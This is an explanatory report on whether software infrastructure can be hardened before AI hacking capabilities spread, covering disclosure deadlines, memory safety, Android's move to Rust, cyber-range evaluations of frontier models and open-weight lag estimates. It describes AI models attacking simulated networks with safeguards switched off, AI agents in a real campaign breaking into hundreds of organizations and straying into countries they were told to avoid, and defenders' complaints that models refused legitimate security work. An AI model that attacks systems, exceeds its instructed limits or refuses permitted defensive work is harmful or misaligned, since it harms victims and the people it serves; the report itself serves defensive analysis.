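# Can Infrastructure Be Hardened Faster Than Dangerous AI Capabilities Arrive?

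## What hardening means and why its speed matters

Hardening a computer system means changing it so that attacks fail or do less damage. Programmers and operators do this by fixing individual flaws, removing whole classes of flaw, or isolating parts of the system so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others. Large hardening projects have usually taken years. That was tolerable for a long time because finding and exploiting flaws was also slow, skilled work. AI systems can now find and exploit flaws faster than most organizations can repair their software.

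Defenders have had access to some of these systems before attackers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began a programme in which about 50 organizations used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find flaws in the essential software they build or maintain. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's report on the programme's first weeks, many other companies will soon have models as capable. The defenders' *head start* is the time between their first use of an AI capability and attackers' access to a comparable one.

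Systems are left exposed if hardening takes longer than the head start lasts. If an electricity company needs eighteen months to harden its systems and attackers get comparable AI after six, the company spends a year open to attacks it may not be able to stop. Both durations vary. A browser maker can change its product much faster than a grid operator can, and work that began before the AI existed leaves less to do afterwards. The head start can also end abruptly if somebody publishes a comparable *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run. Its maker can then no longer withdraw it or limit its use.

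### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A snack machine has ten numbered slots and a keypad. A customer pays, types a number and gets whatever is in that slot. The programmer forgot to make the machine refuse numbers above ten, and the coin box is next on the same wiring, so a customer who types 11 gets the coins.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Typing 11 is an *exploit*, a working attack that uses the vulnerability. Against real software, an exploit is usually a program or a doctored file, and building a reliable one can take an expert far longer than spotting the flaw. The manufacturer fixes the flaw with a *patch*, a change to the software that makes the machine refuse 11. A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. If the owner of the machine at the railway station installs the patch three weeks after the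 manufacturer publishes it, that machine has had a *patch gap* of three weeks.

Several people have to act before the flaw is gone. A researcher discovers it and tells the manufacturer privately. Security researchers call this disclosure, though they also use the word for publishing the details later. An engineer at the manufacturer repeats the experiment to verify the flaw and weighs its urgency against other reports. Someone writes a patch and checks that the machine still works. The manufacturer releases the patch, the public learns of the flaw, and the owners may or may not install the new version. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, uses much the same sequence: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

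Fixing a real product often takes another step. If the manufacturer bought its keypad software from a supplier, the supplier's patch can't protect the machine at the station until the manufacturer builds it into its own product. Willis (2025), of Google's flaw-hunting team Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". The team often encountered it when working on chips and the software that controls them. Willis counts a flaw as fixed only when users have installed the update on their devices.

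So far, AI has sped up the beginning of this sequence more than the rest. Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in about a month, and Anthropic concluded that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, report and patch them. On November 2, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of its own reports to open-source projects listed 5,087 flaws, 629 of them with known patches.

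### The 90-day custom

Researchers who find a flaw customarily publish the details 90 days after telling the vendor, whether or not the vendor has a patch. Publishing immediately would reveal the flaw to attackers, while keeping it secret indefinitely would give the vendor little reason to hurry.

Early results were encouraging. Google (2015) reported that vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero findings by February 2015, 85% of them within 90 days. Among the fixed findings that the team had reported since October 2014, the share was 95%. Both percentages leave out flaws that vendors had not fixed, so they somewhat overstate how well the deadline worked.

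Google Project Zero later added time for users to install patches. Under its 2021 90+30 policy, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing details of the vulnerability. If the patch came out on day 47, the details came out on day 77.

In November 2026 Project Zero abolished those extra days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details no longer protects users. The team now publishes 90 days after its report in nearly every case. The period drops to 60 days on February 2, 2027 and to 30 on January 3, 2028. Vendors had objected to a sudden cut. They feared it would expose flaws they could not yet fix, that engineers would put Project Zero's reports ahead of more severe ones, and that some companies would stop trying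 to meet the deadline.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the timeline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic argues that 90 days made sense when people wrote fixes at human speed and a second discovery of the same flaw was unlikely. Now a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it is harder to keep secret. Project Zero's experience is consistent with this, as the team finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

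Shorter deadlines put pressure on the vendor, but only indirectly on the owner of the machine at the station. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch is released. On that assumption, each machine is exposed for as many days as its owner takes to install the patch. A long head start in finding flaws helps only if the patches are installed before attackers start looking.

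### Three kinds of hardening

Fixing flaws one at a time is the most familiar kind of hardening. Programmers review code, run automatic tests that feed a program random input until it crashes, and have recently begun using AI models to search for flaws. Each repair is small and can begin today. But nobody knows how many flaws remain, new code brings new ones, and every patch has to be distributed and installed on every affected machine. *CHERI* (Watson, Chisnall and colleagues, 2024) describes the result for operating systems and browsers as "patch and pray".

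Removing a whole class of flaw means changing how people build the system, so that a certain mistake becomes impossible or harmless. The snack-machine company could design a keypad controller that can address only slots. Typing 11 would then fail on every machine with that controller, including models whose programmers forgot the check. In software, this usually means using a safer programming language or a processor that enforces the rule. Lord points out in *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products* that code in a language that rules out memory errors needs no further work to stay free of them. The drawback is that somebody must rewrite the old code or replace the old chips. Watson and colleagues say safer languages had made little progress in the most critical software because adopting them could mean rewriting everything.

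Defenders limit what a successful attack can reach because they assume some attacks will get through. The company puts the coin box behind a separate lock. Browser makers do the equivalent with a *sandbox*, which restricts one part of a program to a few of the computer's resources, so an attacker who takes over that part needs another flaw to get out. Sandboxes also have drawbacks. Chromium is the open-source browser underneath Google Chrome, and its *Memory safety* reports that its developers were reaching the limits of sandboxing, because each extra sandbox uses memory and phones respond by shutting down other apps. The developers decided that preventing flaws at the source had become the more efficient way to stay ahead.

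A company can limit how far an attacker gets into its network with measures as simple as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login. Anthropic notes that such measures work without depending on any one patch arriving in time. They are therefore attractive when defenders have only a short head start. However, they leave the flaws in place, and an attacker who can easily find several flaws can also get through several layers of defense.

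### Memory safety and the 70% figure

Engineers have tried harder to remove memory errors than any other class of flaw. A running program keeps its data in numbered cells, and *memory safety* is a guarantee that it cannot read or write cells it should not. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners abroad, gives an example of a program breaking this rule: it asks for item 11 of a ten-item list and gets data from some other list.

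Engineers call protection against that error *spatial* safety. *Temporal* safety protects against using a cell after it has passed to someone else. A temporal error would occur if a customer reserved the sandwich in slot 4 and then cancelled, the owner refilled the slot with a birthday cake, and the old reservation code still opened it. In a real program, either kind of error can let an attacker read secrets, corrupt data or run software they choose.

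The languages C and C++ leave it to the programmer to avoid these errors, and much of the world's operating system, browser and network software is written in them. Rust, a language first fully released in 2015, largely prevents the errors. So does *capability hardware*, of which CHERI is the main design. These processors attach bounds and permissions to every *pointer* (a stored memory address) and enforce them.

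Advocates of these changes often say that about 70% of serious vulnerabilities are memory errors. The figure comes mainly from Microsoft and Chromium. Microsoft found that share among the flaws in its own products that were listed between 2006 and 2018 in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Chromium found it among 912 security bugs of high or critical severity since 2015, and half of the memory errors were temporal. Smaller counts gave similar or higher shares. Lord cites counts in which memory errors made up 32 of 34 serious bugs in an analysis by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and 39 of 58 flaws that attackers used in a single year before the vendors knew of them.

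These counts all come from large C and C++ programs, or from attacks on widely used products, many of which contain such programs, so the figure does not apply to software in general. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which ranks types of published flaws by frequency and severity, has errors typical of websites and databases in the top three places, missing permission checks in fourth, and the first memory error in fifth. Rewriting a web shop in Rust would not fix a missing permission check that lets one customer see another's orders.

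Memory errors rank higher among flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* covers 182 such flaws, and memory errors are one of the two leading categories. The other is *injection*, in which a program treats outside data as commands.

The memory-related share also changes over time. CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages* gives a more recent figure of about 50% for Microsoft. It also says the share for Google's Android, which had moved much of its new code to Rust and Java, fell from 76% to 24% between 2019 and 2024. (A share can fall because there are fewer memory errors or because there are more vulnerabilities of other kinds, so it is weaker evidence than a falling count.) For database software, *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?*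 (2026) examined a decade of reports on seven open-source systems and describes the memory-related share only as "non-trivial". Seventy percent fairly describes a large, old C or C++ program before much work has been done to reduce its memory errors.

### Which infrastructure, and which AI

The infrastructure at stake includes software that thousands of products share, the networks of companies and public bodies, and *operational technology*, meaning the computers that run physical processes such as power grids, water treatment and factories. Changes can reach some of these much faster than others.

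Shared software can be repaired quickly when it fetches its own updates, as a browser can, and one repair then protects many people. Open-source libraries, the ready-made components that other programs contain, are harder to repair quickly because volunteers maintain many of them and each repair must then reach every product that uses the library. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Companies repairing their own code with Anthropic's tools moved faster. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for large projects, agreed with another developer that people who publish flaws they found with AI should at least attach a proposed patch. A later report by CISA and partner agencies concluded that most of the critical open-source projects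 they examined could contain memory errors, even those written in memory-safe languages, partly because they depend on components written in unsafe languages.

On a company network, staff commonly test a patch against their other programs before installing it widely. Patching is harder at a water plant, where restarting a controller may mean stopping a pump, so the work may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Anthropic explicitly exempts critical infrastructure and other hard-to-update software from its new deadlines, and agrees a separate timetable with the vendor. Repairs therefore tend to be slowest where a failure could do physical harm.

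The dangerous AI capability is finding and exploiting software flaws with little human help, not just explaining known ones. Claude Mythos Preview could do this by the spring of 2026. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The need for skilled labour used to limit how many organizations an attacker could target. Anthropic expects that if someone releases a comparable model without strong safeguards, exploiting flawed software will become far cheaper and easier for almost anyone. Anthropic sells both the models and the defensive tools, so some caution about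 its forecasts is reasonable, but the institute's test does not depend on them.

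## How long defenders have before attackers gain the same AI

Anthropic's partners began working with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. How long their head start over attackers lasts depends mostly on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model has to get from a first foothold to a set goal without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete them.

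In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens would probably do better.

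However, the network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks to which it already had access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. But it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. A later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

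OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges, according to a report that Digital Today dates to April 30. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the institute took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. The report came only 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could not have preserved the head start through its own restraint alone.

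AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for models to find. It also follows many recommended defensive practices, so a model could get in only by finding a weakness the range's builders had overlooked.

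AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. According to Constantin, the median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the staff had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

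AISI had switched off the models' *safeguards*, which make the public versions refuse or block hacking requests. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra an advantage. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly cautions that the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

Testing without safeguards makes sense for estimating the deadline, though, because nobody can enforce safeguards on a model that an attacker has downloaded. The lack of a security team is a bigger limitation. Many real companies have staff and software that detect and remove intruders, and the test doesn't show how often they would have stopped these models.

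A separate test suggests that some targets were still too difficult for GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave the model challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

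AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the trend predicted. The research organization METR tracks a similar measure for mostly software tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a fit to METR's data in which the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones.

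### Who could use the models, and when

Under *staged access*, an AI company lets vetted defenders use a model before the public can, or with fewer restrictions. The largest example so far is Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026 with eleven named outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations. It offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

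On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including some in power, water and healthcare, which had been poorly represented in the first group. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme still covered only a small share of them. A hospital outside the programme could benefit from the partners' repairs but could not use Mythos Preview to check its own network.

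In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of this class with safeguards, to the public. The day counts in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put that release on June 9 and the release of its successor, Fable 5.1, on September 1. Between the two releases, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. A government can suspend all access to a model only if the model runs on its developer's computers.

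Staged access continued after public release because safeguards also hinder defenders. A request to test one's own network can look much like a request to attack someone else's. On October 6, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with less automatic blocking. The program has three levels of access, and Glasswing members moved into one of them.

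OpenAI has similar arrangements. In its Trusted Access programme, individuals verify their identity and companies apply through a representative. Users at the highest level received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses legitimate security work less often, according to Edge's *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* (2026). On August 10, OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vetted defenders and expanded Daybreak, a programme that gives them models and other tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals from the leading models.

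Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the "Critical" rating when it launched the model in mid-November, and AISI believes its own results support the rating for both Astra models.

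### How far behind open-weight models are

Ordinary criminals cannot train a leading model or easily steal one, so defenders' lead over them lasts until an open-weight model has the same capabilities. Some open-weight models will help with attacks without having their safeguards removed. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking tasks to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

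Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a measure of general ability designed for comparing models over time. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model reached the score to when the open model's weights were released. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on November 4, 2026, matched Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, matched a score that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

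By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The 64-day figure is more useful for estimating a head start, since it measures how long open models took to catch up. As Raschka acknowledges, both figures leave out any time during which a company used a model privately. This matters here because staged access happens during that time.

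Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running comparison of downloadable and closed systems, put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months on October 16, 2026. In May, Epoch had found an average lag of four months on its index of general ability. The general index may therefore understate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking.

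AISI's July estimate of the lag was a little shorter. The institute tested open and closed models on individual cyber tasks and simulated networks, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months. In a joint assessment also published in July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models on cyber tasks.

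In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the narrowing gap on one general index, using a trend line drawn in June, and found that the lag would reach zero on December 3. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on December 3. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

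### Dating the end of the April head start

Adding Epoch AI's lag to April 7 gives a rough date. An open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview should have appeared between October 7 and November 7, 2026. On this estimate, the head start that began with Project Glasswing is already over. The other measured lags put the end at the same time or earlier:

| Source of the lag | What it measures | Length | April 7 plus the lag |
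|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | June 10, 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months | August 7, 2026 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days | September 29, 2026 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4–7 months | August 7 to November 7, 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6–7 months | October 7 to November 7, 2026 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be the model that ended the head start. It came out three days before the end of Epoch AI's interval, and its general score is higher than the one at which Ergo matched Fable 5. But a general score isn't proof, and the model's predecessor was weaker at hacking than the leading closed models.

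The calculation could be wrong in either direction. It starts from April 7, but Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. If the lag runs from public release, it should start from Fable 5's release on June 9, which moves the interval to between December 9, 2026 and January 9, 2027. Mythos Preview was also an unusually large advance. AISI based its July estimate on progress up to February 2026 and warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps. On June 2, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models in six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

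Attackers may also have gained the capability sooner, since they do not have to wait for an open-weight model. A government might train its own model or steal one, and a criminal might get around a public model's safeguards. As early as June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organizations to prepare. Uren (2026) thought the agencies believed that powerful hacking AI could no longer be restricted to well-meaning users.

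Defenders have gained newer models since April, so an attacker who catches up with Mythos Preview is still behind the newest ones. But the time until attackers catch up starts again with each new model. GPT-6.2 Astra launched in mid-November, and adding Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months suggests that a downloadable model could first become able to break into a network like Zero Energy between mid-May and mid-June 2027.

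### Attackers already use weaker models

Attackers can do a lot of damage before they have anything as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM 5.3, a later model in the series that SaferAI tested, produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. The model had been given security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

By then a real attacker had used AI on a large scale. PaperCut sells print-management software to schools and companies. On August 27, 2026, it issued emergency patches for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI to build exploits for the same flaws, reports GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet.

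The attacker broke into the first real victim in just under four hours and controlled that victim's whole network about two hours later. On September 1 the attacker launched the full campaign with hundreds of AI agents, which broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised systems by the end of the next day, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Nearly half the systems were in education, probably because PaperCut has so many customers there. The agents collected login credentials from 280 systems. They also broke into some systems in countries the attacker had told them to avoid.

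OpenAI's coding tool Codex directed the agents' work, but the agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GreyNoise does not specify which DeepSeek model. In AISI's July comparison, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models that were several months old.

Only 12 of the victims lost control of their whole network, and each takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes. Defenses can't be credited with sparing all the other victims, because the attacker did not follow up every break-in. Still, a web firewall stopped at least one attack completely, and GreyNoise concluded that ordinary hardening helps against attackers who use AI.

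The flaws used in the campaign were public and the patches were four days old, so the AI did not have to discover anything new. The attacker only had to exploit the flaws before the owners repaired them. For that kind of attack, the owners' head start was over by the end of August, at least a month before attackers would be expected to have Mythos Preview's abilities, based on Epoch AI's lag.

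## Android's move to Rust

The PaperCut attacker got in because owners had not yet installed a patch. Memory-safe languages such as Rust keep programmers from introducing some flaws in the first place, so owners have fewer to patch. The best-documented large move to these languages is in Android, Google's operating system for phones. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025, although most of its code was still in unsafe languages as late as 2024.

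### The figures from 2019 to 2025

Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, at first mainly Java and Kotlin. The team later added Rust, which can replace C and C++ even in the parts of the system that control hardware directly.

Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, according to The Hacker News (2025). The number then fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, when reports of all kinds were unusually high. Google (2024) projected 36 for the whole of 2024, based on 27 by September. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, gave the figure of under 20% for 2025. Dividing the counts by the shares also gives a rough number for all the other flaws:

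| | 2019 | 2024 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety vulnerabilities | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all vulnerabilities | 76% | 24% |
| All vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 293 | about 150 |
| Other vulnerabilities (calculated) | about 70 | about 114 |

Memory errors fell by 84%, while other flaws seem to have become more common, which further lowered memory errors' share of the total. If other flaws had stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34% of the total in 2024. Vander Stoep gives only the share for 2025. Google says memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to reach remotely. If so, the risk to users fell by more than the total number of flaws did.

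Rust can't explain the early part of the fall in memory errors. In Google's own Android code, C++ grew far more than Rust from 2020 to 2022. The two grew about equally in 2024, and Rust grew slightly more in 2025. But Google had already reported a decline in 2022, so Java, Kotlin and better C++ probably contributed more at first.

All these figures come from Google, which also decides which reports count as vulnerabilities. Li-Yates (2026), in *justafewbugs*, complains that Google closed eight of his reports as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities and then fixed the flaws anyway. No independent party has settled the dispute, and eight reports are too few to explain a fall of almost 190. The dispute does show that outsiders can count the flaws Google publishes but not the ones it rejects.

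### Why Google left most of the old code alone

Google found that most of a program's flaws are in new or recently changed code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in a piece of code, so if nobody changes it much, fewer and fewer remain. If flaws were spread evenly instead, making the program safe would mean rewriting all of it.

Google describes this as exponential decay. If flaws survive for λ years on average, the share left after t years is e^(−t/λ), and the half-life is about 0.69 × λ. Google observed an average lifetime of about 2.5 years in Android and Chromium, which gives a half-life of about 1.7 years. Five-year-old code should then have about 7.4 (e²) times fewer flaws per line than new code.

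Suppose a team's new C++ code adds 40 memory flaws a year, and flaws have this half-life of 1.7 years. The number of hidden flaws settles at about 100, because at that level the team finds and fixes 40 a year, as many as it adds. The team then starts writing all its new code in Rust but doesn't rewrite any of the old C++. For simplicity, assume the Rust code adds no memory flaws. About 50 flaws remain after 1.7 years, 25 after 3.5 years, and 12 after 5.2 years.

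The team could instead have kept writing C++ and rewritten the older half of its program in Rust. If the program had grown evenly over ten years, that half would contain only about 12 of the 100 flaws, so the rewrite would take a huge amount of work for little benefit.

Real projects switch gradually. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years and whose new code shifts to memory-safe languages over ten years. By the final year of the simulation, memory flaws had dropped significantly, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

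Google based the decay partly on outside research. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 flaws in 11 open-source projects, most of whose code is C or C++. They estimated when each flaw entered the code from the dates of the lines around its fix. The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years, with a half-life of 1,041 days. Flaws lasted an average of 758 days in Chromium and 1,733 days in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The estimate for a single flaw could be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out in the averages. An exponential curve fitted the data well for lifetimes of up to about eleven years, which covers 94% of the flaws.

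With that longer average lifetime, new code has only 3.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. The lifetimes were also growing by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that programmers were adding flaws at least as fast as they fixed them.

Decay alone doesn't explain Android's results. If Android had added no memory flaws after 2019, the yearly count would have fallen from 223 to about 30 by 2024 with a 2.5-year average lifetime, or to about 66 with a four-year average. Google projected 36, even though Android had added a lot of new C++ for several years. Google noted that the results were better than its simulation and suggested that its efforts to make the remaining C and C++ safer may have helped. A company that copies only the switch to Rust would probably see a slower fall.

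### What Rust costs and saves

Security work usually competes with new features for engineers' time. Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, reports that Rust saved time. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. Developers also had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. (Rolling back means withdrawing a change after adding it to the product, which can hold up other teams.)

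To make the comparison fairer, Google counted only changes by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages, and grouped the changes by size. But the choice of language wasn't random. If developers tended to use Rust for new components and C++ for repairs to complicated old ones, the C++ changes would look worse for reasons unrelated to the language.

Such doubts matter less because the difference in safety is so large. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One vulnerability is a tiny sample, and much of the Rust is too new for people to have found all its vulnerabilities. But even if nine out of ten were still hidden, Rust would have 2 per million lines, 500 times fewer than C and C++.

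### Obstacles

Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, can't check everything an operating system has to do. Programmers mark some sections as *unsafe*, for instance where they control hardware directly or call C++ code. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If memory flaws were as common in those lines as in C++, they would contain about 200. Vander Stoep points out that most of Rust's checks still apply in unsafe blocks, and that reviewers look at them especially closely.

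The one potential vulnerability was in unsafe code in an image library called CrabbyAVIF. Google fixed it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, which places guard areas around some blocks of memory so that a program running past the end of such a block crashes instead of corrupting other data. But Google had not yet made Scudo mandatory for phone makers, and the crash reports did not clearly show what had gone wrong, which slowed the response. Android still needs its older defenses as well as Rust.

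Leaving old code in place also means that Rust and C++ code must constantly exchange data, and a memory error in the C++ code can still corrupt data that the Rust code uses. Google has built tools to make this exchange safer and easier, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for the same purpose.

Programmers also have to learn the language. Rust's advantage in review time grew noticeably between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the team had gained experience. A company new to Rust may therefore save less time in its first years. Google is adding a course on unsafe code to its training, since mistakes there are the hardest for the compiler to catch.

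Google has less influence over code from other companies. Android's security bulletin for November 2026 listed 216 vulnerabilities, 23 of them critical (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*). The list includes flaws in components from chip companies such as Qualcomm and MediaTek, and MediaTek describes its critical flaws as memory errors. The total is not comparable with Google's yearly counts, which cover only its own and open-source code. Monthly totals also vary a lot, and the October updates fixed only 25 flaws (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*).

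Android's own C++ code also still has serious flaws. The most prominent one in the November bulletin was a memory error in a C++ file that could let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything.

Phone makers and carriers send out Android updates on their own schedules, and some phones stop getting them. A researcher who publishes as Mark B described a flaw that lets an attacker cut off calls, including emergency calls. He says phones with Android 12 and 13 contain the same flawed code but do not receive the fix that newer versions get. Rust code in the latest version of Android does not protect those phones.

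### Linux and the request for roadmaps

Android is built on the Linux kernel, whose developers were slower to accept Rust. They treated it as an experiment until December 2025, when the kernel's senior maintainers agreed at a meeting in Tokyo to keep it permanently. Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust for Linux project, wrote that "Rust is here to stay", according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025).

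By then millions of Android 16 phones had Rust code in their kernels, and the amount of Rust in Linux had grown fivefold in a year. These figures come from daily.dev's summary of an article by the Linux news site LWN. The maintainers of the graphics code also planned to require Rust for new drivers within about a year. (A driver is the software that controls a particular piece of hardware.)

Build tools are a bigger obstacle to adopting Rust in Linux than in Android. Google chooses the compilers and supported processors for Android, while people build Linux for a wide range of machines with many different tools. Ojeda warned that Rust did not yet work with every processor type, compiler and kernel configuration. Until it does, maintainers who replace a C component with a Rust one may leave some users without that component.

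The US government tried to get other companies to plan how they would remove memory errors from their code. CISA and the FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024) asked makers of software for critical infrastructure to publish such a plan, called a *memory-safety roadmap*, by January 1, 2026. Each roadmap was to put the most important code first, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption. Products whose support was due to end before 2030 were exempt. The agencies also called it dangerous to start new product lines in C or C++ where a safe alternative was readily available.

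After public comments, CISA and FBI revised *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) to acknowledge that moving to safe languages takes significant time and resources. The new version suggested an order of work much like Android's, in which companies write new components in safe languages, protect old code with compiler or hardware features, and later rewrite the riskiest parts. The deadline stayed essentially the same, at the end of 2025. In June of that year, CISA (2025) and its partners published a guide to the obstacles companies face.

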